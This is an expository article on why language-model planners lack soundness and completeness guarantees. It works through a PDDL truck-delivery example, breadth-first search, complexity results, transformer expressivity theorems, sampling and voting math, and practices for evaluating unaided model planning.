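# Soundness and completeness in planning with foundation models: why the guarantees are missing and how systems are built to restore them

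## What planning is, and what soundness and completeness promise

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to find, in advance, a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a desired one. Typical problems come from logistics, elevator control, manufacturing and robotics, and a program that solves them is called a planner. Two properties determine how far a user can rely on a planner. It is sound if every plan it returns works in the formal description of the problem, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists.

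Foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad data, can write plans too. They produce their output piece by piece from a probability distribution, and the most familiar kind are the language models behind chatbots. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) point out in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that such a model guarantees neither soundness nor completeness, however good it is. Engineers who want these guarantees have to get them from another part of the system, so it helps to know where a classical planner gets them.

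### States, actions and a truck

Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, an appeal to language-model researchers to adopt the planning field's standards, define a classical planning problem by six components:

- a finite set of states S
- an initial state s₀ in S
- a set of goal states G within S
- a set of actions A, of which only some, A(s), are applicable in a given state s
- a transition function f, where f(a, s) is the single state that results from taking action a in state s
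- a cost c(a, s), never negative, for each action

A valid plan is a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ in which each action is applicable in the state reached by the actions before it, and the last action leads to a goal state.

The number of states grows too fast for anyone to write out S and f by hand. Instead, people usually describe a state by the facts that are true in it, and an action by its preconditions (facts that must hold before it) and its effects (facts that it makes true or false). This approach goes back to STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built at the Stanford Research Institute in 1971. Its input language stayed in use long after the planner itself. The standard notation today is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues designed in 1998 for the first International Planning Competition. In PDDL, the domain file defines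 the kinds of facts and the actions, and the problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. The domain file is the domain model, the formal account of what each action requires and does.

Corrêa and colleagues explain planning with a truck, a package and two cities. In the version here, the truck and the package both start in Paris, a road joins Paris and London, and the goal is to have the package in London. Three actions are available:

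```
(:action load
  :parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?c - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?c) (at ?p ?c))
  :effect (and (not (at ?p ?c)) (in ?p ?t)))

(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (road ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (not (at ?t ?from)) (at ?t ?to)))

(:action unload
  :parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?c - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?c) (in ?p ?t))
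  :effect (and (not (in ?p ?t)) (at ?p ?c)))
```

The problem file supplies the rest:

```
(:objects t1 - truck  p1 - package  paris london - city)
(:init (at t1 paris) (at p1 paris)
       (road paris london) (road london paris))
(:goal (at p1 london))
```

Names that begin with a question mark are placeholders, which a planner fills with objects of the right type. The transition function follows from the effects. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) treats a state s as a complete list of facts, each either asserted or negated, and writes the result of an action with effects L as (s \ L̄) ∪ L, where L̄ contains the negation of everything in L. The action removes whatever contradicts its effects, adds the effects, and leaves all other facts unchanged. Driving from Paris to London changes two facts about the truck and none about the package,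 so a package aboard the truck stays aboard and travels with it.

Five facts can change in this problem (the truck is in Paris or in London; the package is in Paris, in London or in the truck), which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations of true and false. Only six are possible, because the truck can be in two places and the package in three. The six, with the truck's position first, are (Paris, Paris), (Paris, aboard), (London, aboard), (London, London), (London, Paris) and (Paris, London). The goal concerns only the package, so two of the six are goal states.

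### Breadth-first search by hand

Breadth-first search is one of the simplest planners. It keeps a queue of states, which at first holds only the initial state. It takes the state at the front and tests whether the goal holds there. If not, it applies every applicable action and adds each resulting state that has not already been reached to the back of the queue, recording the action and the state it came from. On the truck problem, it runs as follows.

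| State from the queue | Applicable actions | Resulting states | Added to the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Paris, Paris) | load; drive to London | (Paris, aboard); (London, Paris) | both |
| (Paris, aboard) | unload; drive to London | (Paris, Paris); (London, aboard) | (London, aboard) |
| (London, Paris) | drive to Paris | (Paris, Paris) | nothing |
| (London, aboard) | unload; drive to Paris | (London, London); (Paris, aboard) | (London, London) |
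| (London, London) | the goal holds, so the search stops | | |

Following the notes back from (London, London) gives the plan: load, drive to London, unload. The search never adds the sixth state to the queue, in which the truck has delivered the package and returned to its starting point.

The search is sound, meaning that any plan it returns is valid, provided that the successor function (the code that lists the next states) and the goal test agree with the domain model. Every state in the queue after the first was produced by applying an applicable action to an earlier state and computing the outcome with the transition function. The notes therefore always contain a chain of legal steps from the initial state, and the search returns a chain only after its final state passes the goal test.

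To see that the search is complete, suppose that a valid plan exists and passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. The search starts with s₀ in the queue. When it takes sᵢ from the queue, it generates every state that can follow, including sᵢ₊₁, and adds sᵢ₊₁ to the queue if it has not done so already. So every state on the path, up to the goal state sₙ, enters the queue unless the search finds another goal state first. The queue cannot grow forever, because S is finite and no state enters twice. Dropping repeated states preserves completeness, because what can happen after (Paris, Paris) is the same however the truck and the package got there.

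The argument for completeness fails if the search discards a state it has not explored. If, to save memory, the search kept only one new state from each round, it might keep (London, Paris), where the truck has left without the package. The only move from there leads back to the start, which the search has already seen, so it would stop without finding a plan. The search would no longer be complete, though it would still be sound because it never returned an invalid plan.

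Without the two road facts in the problem file, driving is impossible, and the search can only load the package and unload it again. It visits (Paris, Paris) and (Paris, aboard), finds the goal in neither, and empties the queue. This proves that no plan exists. The two states form a closed set, meaning that no applicable action leads out of it, and the set contains the initial state but no goal state. Another program could check this without repeating the search. An empty queue is proof only if the search is complete. The version that kept one state per round also ended with an empty queue, even though its problem had a three-step solution.

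Finiteness also matters when no plan exists. With infinitely many states, a breadth-first search that has found nothing after a year may be about to find a plan or may run forever. If a planning language allows infinitely many objects, no algorithm can decide for every problem in that language whether a plan exists.

### Sound, complete and optimal

The classic wording of the two guarantees comes from McAllester and Rosenblitt's 1991 proof about their own algorithm. As *A Domain-Independent Algorithm for Plan Adaptation* gives it, an algorithm is sound if, whenever it returns a plan for initial conditions I and goal G, executing the steps in any situation that satisfies I always produces a state in which G is true. It is complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Neither property implies the other. A program that never returns a plan is sound but not complete. A program that prints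 "load, drive to London, unload" for every problem is complete on the two versions of the truck problem above, because it finds the plan in the one version that has one, but it is not sound, because it prints the same steps when there is no road.

Real planners, too, can have one property without the other. The original STRIPS algorithm worked backward from the goal with a stack of subgoals and always tackled the top one. Katz and colleagues describe it as sound but incomplete, though still a powerful planner for the 1970s. Partial-order planning, which they date to the 1980s, searches among unfinished plans and was both sound and complete. Graphplan, from 1995, looks for plans up to a fixed length and becomes complete only by raising the limit after each failure. With a limit of two steps, it would find nothing in the truck problem, which would show only that no plan of two steps or fewer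 exists.

A third property, optimality, requires a planner to return a plan with the lowest total cost. A sound and complete planner may return "drive to London, drive to Paris, load, drive to London, unload", which is a valid plan with two wasted steps. Breadth-first search is optimal when all actions cost the same, because it reaches states in order of how many actions they are from the start. If costs differ, it may miss a plan with more actions but a lower total cost.

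Larger problems need a heuristic, an estimate of the distance from a state to the goal that the planner uses to choose which state to explore next. A heuristic that never overestimates is called admissible, and *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) notes that it guarantees optimal plans when used with certain search algorithms. In the truck problem, a heuristic could ignore the driving and count only a load and an unload for a package that is in the wrong city and not yet loaded. Its estimate at the start is two, which doesn't overestimate the true distance of three.

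Satisficing planning is the search for any valid plan. It can be much easier than cost-optimal planning, which requires a plan with the lowest possible cost. In Blocksworld, a standard test domain in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks, every problem can be solved without search by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the goal stacks from the bottom up. Finding a shortest plan in the same domain is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. Katz and colleagues warn against generalising from results on domains like this one to planning as a whole.

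### What the guarantee leaves out

All of these properties hold relative to the domain model. The problem file above includes a road across the English Channel, but no such road exists, and a truck going from Paris to London has to board a train or a ferry. Breadth-first search therefore returns a plan that satisfies every definition given so far but that no driver could carry out. If someone corrects the file by deleting the road but forgets to add the ferry, the search will prove that delivery is impossible, even though trucks make the crossing every day.

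The classical setting also assumes that the planner knows the full initial state, that each action has exactly one outcome, and that the state of the world is always fully observable. If loading sometimes fails because the package slips, the transition function is wrong and the guarantees no longer hold. Other branches of planning drop these assumptions one at a time, for instance by giving actions probabilistic outcomes or durations, and each branch needs its own definition of a solution.

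Katz and colleagues consider the objection that a strict test of validity may penalise systems that are useful in practice, since people often use language models for tasks described in ordinary prose, with shifting goals and no written rules about what each action does. They reply that such a task falls outside standard planning until someone picks out a well-defined version of it, for which correctness can be checked. This seems right, but it moves the difficulty to writing the domain model. Soundness has no meaning for an informal request until somebody writes that model, and the guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in it.

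Completeness also puts no bound on how long a planner may take. With one truck, m cities and k packages, the truck problem has m(m + 1)ᵏ states. Ten cities and ten packages give about 259 billion states, and listing them at one byte each would take about 259 gigabytes. With twenty packages, there are roughly 7 × 10²¹ states.

A cleverer algorithm can often avoid visiting most of these states, but there are strong reasons to think that none can do so on every problem. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with input size, with no limit on time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class.

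The proof that planning belongs to the class uses a recursive procedure. To find out whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another, the procedure tries every possible state as a halfway point and checks whether each half can be done in at most N/2 steps, using the same method. In the truck problem, (London, aboard) would serve as a halfway point between the start and (London, London). With n facts there are at most 2ⁿ states, so no shortest plan needs more than 2ⁿ steps, and n halvings reduce that to single steps. The procedure therefore holds only about n states in memory at once. But it can be slow, because it may have to try all 2ⁿ halfway points at each of n levels, with two checks for each, or up to 2ⁿ⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ checks in all. For the five changeable facts of the truck problem, that is about a billion checks, whereas breadth-first search took five states from its queue.

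To prove the other half of the result, Bylander turned each possible move of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, into a planning action. Any computation that uses only polynomial memory can therefore be written as a planning problem, so a fast method for all planning problems would also be a fast method for all of those computations. Planning remains this hard in general even if each action is limited to two positive preconditions and two effects. The load, drive and unload actions are already within that limit. This does not make delivery problems hard in themselves, but the result shows that simple actions do not guarantee an easy problem. The shortest plan can also be exponentially long, in which case even writing it down takes too much time.

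Nearly everyone in the field assumes that PSPACE-complete problems have no fast algorithm, but Bylander acknowledged that this is an assumption. Whether P equals NP, a better-known question about an apparently easier class of problems, was also still open when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reviewed it on 3 December 2026 in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). That autumn, OpenAI refuted a related assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic problem about logical formulas, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Fortnow makes clear in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm does not extend to NP problems in general. Bylander's theorem never depended on the hypothesis.

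In practice, planners often run out of time or memory before they finish searching. Corrêa and colleagues ran three leading planners on 360 new problems from eight competition domains, with limits of 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. The planners solved 204, 227 and 234 of the problems. When a planner stops at such a limit, its queue still holds states to explore, so the user doesn't learn whether a plan exists.

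### How a foundation model writes a plan

A language model receives the planning problem as text and returns the plan as text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a score zᵢ for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, usually by pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), where T is the temperature. The program that runs the model draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The process repeats on the longer text until the program draws a token that marks the end.

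The temperature, T, controls how random the model's choice is. Suppose the plan so far is "load, drive to London" and only two continuations have scores worth considering, "unload" with 2 and "load" with 0. At a temperature of 1, the model writes "unload" with probability 0.88. Otherwise it writes "load", whose precondition fails because the package is already aboard. At 0.1, the temperature that Corrêa and colleagues set for most of their models, the probability of "load" drops to about two in a billion. They also set top-p to 0.5, which restricts the choice to the smallest set of most probable tokens that together make up at least half of the total probability. Here that leaves only "unload". But if the scores were reversed, the same settings would make the wrong action practically certain.

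A reasoning model is a foundation model that has learned to write a long chain of intermediate text before its answer. The chain may list states and actions much as the table above does. It can be very long, and on some problems Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached its limit of 65,536 tokens of such text. The model generates these tokens the same way it generates any others. Nothing in the procedure ensures that it applies the transition function correctly or keeps a record of the states it has not yet tried. *Thought of Search* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers who propose ways of planning with language models rarely analyse soundness or completeness.

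A model can still plan well. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 problems, eleven more than the best of the three planners. Corrêa and colleagues counted a plan only after a separate program had checked it against the PDDL files.

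## Why a plan sampled from a model carries neither guarantee

A foundation model can outscore the best classical planners, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did, and still be neither sound nor complete. Researchers have offered several explanations: that generation never consults the domain model, that small errors add up over a long plan, and that a network does too little computation per token for so hard a problem. Some of these arguments are much stronger than others. If compounding error were the only problem, a sufficiently accurate model would solve it, but no gain in accuracy can prove that a model is sound or complete.

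### Nothing makes the model apply the transition function

Breadth-first search checks an action's preconditions and computes its effects before adding the resulting state to its queue. A language model scores possible next tokens using weights trained to fit examples and increase reward. Those scores may agree with the domain model on every problem anyone has tried. But the program that runs the language model never checks them against the domain model, so an inapplicable action can enter the plan.

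A model can produce invalid plans even without random sampling. As Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, the computation in a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, is deterministic. Greedy decoding removes the randomness in choosing tokens by always taking the most likely one. If the resulting plan is invalid, the system returns the same invalid plan on every run.

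A planner can also be random and sound. Suppose a program starts from the initial state of the truck problem, picks one of the applicable actions at random, computes the new state, and repeats this until the goal holds. Its plans average 15 actions where three would do, but every plan it returns is valid, because each action was applicable when the program chose it and the goal test passed at the end.

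For a language model with greedy decoding, the equivalent claim would be that its billions of weights produce a valid plan for every solvable problem that could be put in the prompt. Nobody has proved anything like this for a model in general use. Completeness is missing for a similar reason. Generation stops when the program draws the end marker, even if the model has not tried every possibility.

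In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) call the single-prompt method inherently unsound and incomplete. They are right about the method, which runs the same way whatever the model's weights are. But this does not rule out weights that encode a correct planner, and some theorems about transformers imply that such weights exist.

### Compounding error

Suppose a model gets each step of a plan right with probability p, the steps succeed or fail independently, and one wrong step ruins the plan. A plan of n steps is then valid with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step plan is valid about 37% of the time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who concluded from it in 2023 that models generating text token by token are doomed on long outputs.

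The same formula also gives grounds for optimism, because a gain in accuracy per step that hardly shows on a short test can multiply the length of task a model can finish. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) solves the formula for the length at which the success rate falls to a chosen value s, giving n = ln s / ln p. For a success rate of one half, that is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%.

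Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy per step stays constant, using a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers, then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the number and keep a running total, without writing any intermediate text. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, had gone wrong in more than half of its runs. The researchers then altered the record of earlier turns, and the more wrong totals they put in it, the worse the models did at turn 100. Errors made further errors more likely, which is worse than the constant accuracy the formula assumes.

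Reasoning models did much better. With intermediate text switched on, Qwen3 kept its accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier total was wrong. When asked for the sum of a long list in a single turn, OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps. A reasoning model can also correct an earlier step before it gives its final answer, but one inapplicable action left in the final plan still makes the plan invalid.

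Arbuzov and colleagues object that most tokens are easy to get right. They cite measurements in which only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended much on distant context, and they propose a separate error rate for these key tokens. If k of a text's n tokens are key tokens, the probability that the text is correct is roughly (1 − e₁)ᵏ(1 − e₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where e₁ is the error rate on key tokens and e₂ is the much smaller rate on the rest, which shrinks as context accumulates. If k grows far more slowly than n, long texts are much more likely to be correct than LeCun's argument suggests. Arbuzov and colleagues concede that nobody has yet measured all of these quantities together on one benchmark. The objection probably has limited force for planning, because whether an action is applicable depends on the state that all the earlier actions have produced. The number of key tokens should therefore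 grow in proportion to the plan's length, which makes the decay exponential again.

Errors can also cluster on particular steps. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) studied Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of n pieces change places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They put the solution strategy in the prompt and asked for each move in a separate call. The models made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few they were wrong more than half the time, and consistently so. For OpenAI's o4-mini, voting among repeated answers raised the success rate from 14% to 76% at n = 11, but at n = 12 the success rate with voting was only 16%.

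Voting can work very well in one case and fail in the next because it favors the answer the model gives more often. Suppose two answers compete, the right one gets each vote with probability p, and the program accepts the first answer to lead by k votes. The right answer then wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). With k = 3, if the model gets a step right 92% of the time, voting gets it wrong about once in 1,500 cases. If the model gets a step right 40% of the time, voting gets it right in only 23% of cases, and raising k to 10 cuts that to under 2%.

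When a model is usually right at every step, voting can keep errors from accumulating over a long plan. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) showed this with the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves n disks among three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. With one step per call, voting, and a filter for suspicious answers, the system made the million or so moves for twenty disks without a mistake. But this was a system built around a model, and the puzzle has a simple, well-known strategy.

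Data on more varied work do not settle how errors accumulate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI agent succeeds 50% of the time. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, as Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the length for 80% success would be about a third of the length for 50%. It was measured at a quarter to a sixth. Ord has since concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on.

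*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) replies that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve. Suppose the risk of failure is 1% per step in half of the tasks and 10% in the other half. The agent gets through the first ten steps in 63% of tasks, and through the next ten in 75% of those that remain. The success rate rises because most of the hard tasks have already failed, even though the risk per step within each task stays constant.

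### Fixed computation per token

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argue that a model cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own, because it spends constant time on each token, however hard the question. When asked whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms in first-order logic, it answers "yes" or "no" as quickly as it answers an easy question, although no fixed amount of time is enough to settle all such questions. In a footnote, they exclude intermediate text from this argument, saying that it changes the original prompt.

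Theorists have made the argument exact for models that answer without generating intermediate text. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all positions in parallel, so a longer input adds parallel work but no sequential steps. If the numbers inside the network have about log n bits of precision for an input of length n, the transformer can decide only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. Kolaitis and Sengupta sketch the proof, which builds a small circuit for each operation in a layer and joins the circuits together. The combined circuit has fixed depth because the number of layers is fixed.

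Planning lies outside TC⁰. Every problem in TC⁰ can be solved with logarithmic memory, and a classic theorem shows that polynomial memory solves strictly more problems than logarithmic memory. Because planning is PSPACE-complete, no transformer of this kind can correctly decide, for every planning problem, whether a plan exists without generating intermediate text. Unlike most results in this area, this one needs no unproved assumption. If a widely held conjecture is true, these transformers cannot even decide in every case whether one node of a directed graph can be reached from another, which is planning with all the states written out.

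Intermediate text changes the result, so Kambhampati's footnote leaves out the most important case. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked what a transformer can decide if it may write a given number of tokens before answering. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, removed the limit on tokens and instead restricted the context window, the amount of text the network can read at once.

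| Tokens before the answer to an input of length n | What transformers can decide |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | only problems that logarithmic memory can solve |
| about n | everything a finite-state machine can decide, and nothing that needs more than linear memory |
| polynomial in n | exactly P, the problems with polynomial-time algorithms |
| unlimited, with a window polynomial in n | exactly PSPACE |

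Merrill and Sabharwal prove that polynomially many tokens are enough for P by constructing a transformer that imitates a Turing machine. Each token records the symbol that the machine writes and the direction in which its head moves. The network adds up the earlier moves to get the head's current position, then reads the symbol there from the latest token written at that position. The construction needs idealised attention and a small change to the usual transformer design. Such a transformer could run breadth-first search on a written-out graph without error.

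P is still too small for planning unless P equals PSPACE. Even if we consider only problems with plans of polynomial length, planning belongs to NP, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method, as *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (2014) explains. Li and Wang's result does cover planning in general, which they list among the problems a fixed-size transformer could solve in principle. However, the number of tokens grows with the imitated machine's running time multiplied by its memory use, and for planning that running time may be exponential.

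All these theorems concern what a transformer can do with some setting of its weights. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe relating them to trained models as a central challenge for the field. The theorems refute the claim that a transformer's architecture prevents it from planning, but they give no reason to think that any existing model contains a correct planner.

A deployed model also has a fixed window and fixed precision, whereas most of the proofs let one or both grow with the input. In *The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management*, Cui, Wei and He (2026) show that when both are fixed, what the system can compute depends on the program that decides which text the model sees when the window overflows. If that program replaces old text with a summary of limited length, the whole system has only constant memory and cannot even check whether two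 arbitrarily long strings are equal. If it moves the window along the text and appends each new token at the end, the system can compute whatever linear memory allows. If it lets the model run programs, the system can compute anything computable, but that power comes from the programs, regardless of the transformer.

If total output is also capped, incompleteness is easy to prove. The Tower of Hanoi with sixteen disks takes 65,535 moves. A model limited to 65,536 tokens, using one per move, would have room for that plan but not for the 131,071 moves that seventeen disks require. Any fixed cap excludes some solvable problems in this way. Classical planners run out of memory too, but breadth-first search is proven to find a plan if one exists, given enough time and memory. No proof shows that a language model will make good use of a higher token limit.

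A cap on output length can also matter long before the plan itself is too long to write, because the model may need intermediate text to find the plan. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves minimum lengths of intermediate text for a range of algorithmic problems, using a simplified form of attention. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) proves, for an abstract description of language models, that deciding reachability in a graph takes a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to the size of the input. The leading reasoning models tested in the paper used roughly that many tokens and failed when limited to fewer. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports similar behaviour on problems from group theory. Small transformers trained for the task were perfectly accurate with their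 intermediate text and fell to chance when the researchers erased it. For openly available reasoning models, text of bounded length helped less as the input grew.

### Exploring without a record

Whether extra tokens bring a model closer to completeness depends on how it uses them. Breadth-first search is complete because it drops a state only if it has reached that state before. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) examines whether the search in reasoning models' intermediate text is similarly systematic.

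They start from a problem with states, allowed moves and goals, as in classical planning, and define an exploration as a sequence of states that begins at the initial one. They call it systematic if it has three properties:

- validity: the problem allows every move from one state to the next
- effectiveness: the sequence contains at least one goal state
- necessity: every state contributes, either by leading to a goal or by helping to rule out a dead end

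A model that lacks this discipline wanders. To show how wandering reduces the chance of success, Lu and colleagues consider a search for any of m solutions at the bottom of a binary tree of depth d. At each branching, the model keeps the branch it needs with probability q and otherwise misses it and everything beneath it. They give the probability of finding at least one solution as 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))ᵐ. This formula treats the m solutions as independent, but solutions that share a branch are lost together, so the true probability is somewhat lower.

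With q = 0.95 and 20 solutions, the formula gives 99.99% at depth 20, 95% at depth 40, 63% at depth 60 and 12% at depth 100. Someone who tested the model only up to depth 20 would see an almost perfect record and could easily mistake the model for a complete search. More thinking time would not help at greater depths, because the formula already allows for unlimited steps. The model fails because it drops branches and keeps no list from which to recover them.

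The transcripts that Lu and colleagues collected contain many such lapses. Models skipped parts of the search space, backtracked to the wrong place, returned to states they had already tried, and gave final answers that contradicted their working. One model, asked to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8, alternated between two failing ideas until it used up its token budget, although 8 × (2 + 13 − 12) is a solution.

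In one experiment, six reasoning models had to list every distinct ordering of a list with repeated elements. The share of orderings each model found fell as the number of orderings grew, though it fell later for the larger models. The strongest of the six were OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025, and the drop may come later still for newer models. A later drop would still match the formula's prediction for a higher q, whereas completeness requires q to be exactly 1.

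### Sampling again and again

Because a single sample may fail to find a plan, a program can sample many candidates and keep any that pass an outside check. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the checker makes such a system sound, while its completeness depends on whether the model can generate every candidate that might be needed.

Let p be the probability that a single sample contains a valid plan for the problem. If samples are independent, at least one of k samples succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.01, 100 samples give a 63% chance of success, and reaching 99% takes 459 samples. For small p, reaching 99% takes about 4.6/p samples, which is about 4.6 million if p is one in a million.

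Under greedy decoding, every sample is the same, so p is either 0 or 1. Cut-offs such as top-p can also make p zero by excluding a token that every valid plan needs. Without a cut-off, softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so repeated sampling will eventually produce any plan that fits within the length limit. This guarantee is very weak, because a program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would also have it, and its chance of producing a particular 30-token plan on each try would be 1 in 10¹⁵⁰.

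The value of p also differs from problem to problem, which an average hides. If half of the problems in a test set have p = 0.02 and the other half have p = 0, the average is 0.01, but 459 samples per problem will solve almost exactly half of them. Something like this probably happened in a comparison on 100 make-24 puzzles in *How Far are LLMs from Real Search?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025). A single attempt by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solved 17 of the puzzles, while ordinary depth-first search solved all 100. If each attempt had a 17% chance of solving any given puzzle, ten attempts would contain a correct answer to about 84 of them. Majority voting, which the paper counts as ten search steps, solved 23, and choosing the best of several attempts solved 27. Part of the shortfall comes from choosing the wrong answer among the samples, but it also suggests that many of the puzzles had a p well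 below the average.

When every sample fails, what the user learns depends on p, the probability that a single sample is a valid plan. Suppose a problem has a 50% chance of being solvable, and p is 0.01 if it is. After 100 failures, the chance that a plan exists drops to 27%, and after 459 it is about 1%. But if p is one in a million, 459 failures leave the chance at almost exactly 50%. The user can rarely know p for a new problem, and so learns almost nothing from failure, whereas an empty queue in a complete search proves that no plan exists.

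### What a test record can show

Testing is the usual way to gain confidence in software that nobody can prove correct, and it gives real but limited assurance. If a model's true error rate is e, the probability that it returns valid plans for all 300 problems in a test is (1 − e)³⁰⁰. This probability falls to 5% when e is about 1%, so a tester who sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 1%. One invalid plan among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. As a rule of thumb, n trials without failure give a bound of 3/n, so showing that errors are rarer than one in a million takes about three million trials without failure.

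Measuring high reliability therefore takes many tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimates the task lengths at which agents succeed 50% and 80% of the time, but its task set is too small for a confident estimate at 95%.

The bound holds only for problems drawn in the same way as the test problems, and for the same model with the same settings. A change that makes no difference to a classical planner can invalidate the bound. *Planning in the LLM Era* notes that GPT-5 comes close to the coverage of LAMA, a strong classical planner, on existing domains but does worse when the names in the problem are obfuscated. Greater depth can also invalidate the bound, as the binary tree shows.

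Soundness and completeness are claims about all problems, so no test record of this kind can establish them, though one invalid plan refutes soundness and one missed plan refutes completeness. Even in a single delivery domain with ten cities and ten packages, 300 successful tests, each from a different starting position, would cover roughly one in 860 million of the possible positions.

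## How to measure an unaided model's planning

Test results cannot prove that a model is sound or complete, but they can measure how often it plans correctly unaided. In an unaided test, the model is given the problem and returns a plan, with no tools, no search program around it and no second attempt. Anyone who builds on the model needs to know its success rate to judge how much work the rest of the system has to do.

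This rate is easy to measure badly. Katz and colleagues argue that many papers on planning with language models repeat mistakes that the planning field corrected long ago. The field corrected much of this through the International Planning Competition, whose organisers run every entry on problems the entrants have not seen, with the same hardware and the same limits on time and memory. A careful test of a language model uses most of the same practices.

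### Problems and checks

Solutions to many standard planning problems are on the web, so a model may have been trained on them. One popular set of make-24 puzzles, for example, came from a public website. Evaluators can avoid this by generating new problems. Free programs for more than 60 PDDL domains generate random problems whose size is set by a few parameters, such as the number of blocks.

Two generated problem files may contain the same problem, differing only in the names of the objects or the order of the facts, so that one solution fits both. Someone who trains a model on generated problems should therefore separate training and test problems by size and check that the larger ones are harder. Katz and colleagues give an example from Blocksworld, where moving a block takes two actions, lifting it and putting it down. If the tester caps plans at ten steps, no solution moves more than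 five blocks, even in a problem with twenty.

Results on new problems in a familiar domain are also weak evidence of how well a model plans in unfamiliar ones. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) trained models on ten domains and tested them on two others. High scores on the first ten did not carry over. In the unseen domains, most plans respected the preconditions but often looped or never reached the goal.

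Every plan then has to go through a verifier, a program that checks it against the domain model. The usual verifier for PDDL is VAL, which starts from the initial state, tests each action's preconditions, applies its effects, and tests the goal at the end. Given "drive to London, load, unload" for the truck problem, VAL would reject the second action because the truck is in London and the package is still in Paris. This check is fast even for long plans.

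Without a reliable plan validator, invalid plans can pass as successes. People tend to accept plans that look plausible. Some benchmarks use another language model as the judge, which Katz and colleagues consider unreliable for planning. Checking code written for a single task may not test whether each action is on the permitted list. The official answers can also be wrong. In the trip-planning part of Google's Natural Plan benchmark, *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) found that the answers count a travel day as time spent in both places.

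### Names

Obfuscation replaces the meaningful names in a problem and changes nothing else. In the truck problem, "drive" might become "attack" or "x7q" wherever it occurs. Drew McDermott brought such problems into the 1998 competition to check that planners did not depend on a particular domain. A classical planner never uses the meaning of a name, so obfuscation does not change its results. A language model can guess from ordinary English that a package goes into a truck before the truck leaves, and might write a valid plan without using the preconditions.

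The cleanest comparison gives a model the same problems with their original names and with meaningless ones. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced a growing share of the names in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless tokens. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, solved 27 problems with the original names and 16 with all of them replaced. The states and shortest plans were identical, so the drop must come from the names or from chance. Forty problems are too few to measure the drop precisely.

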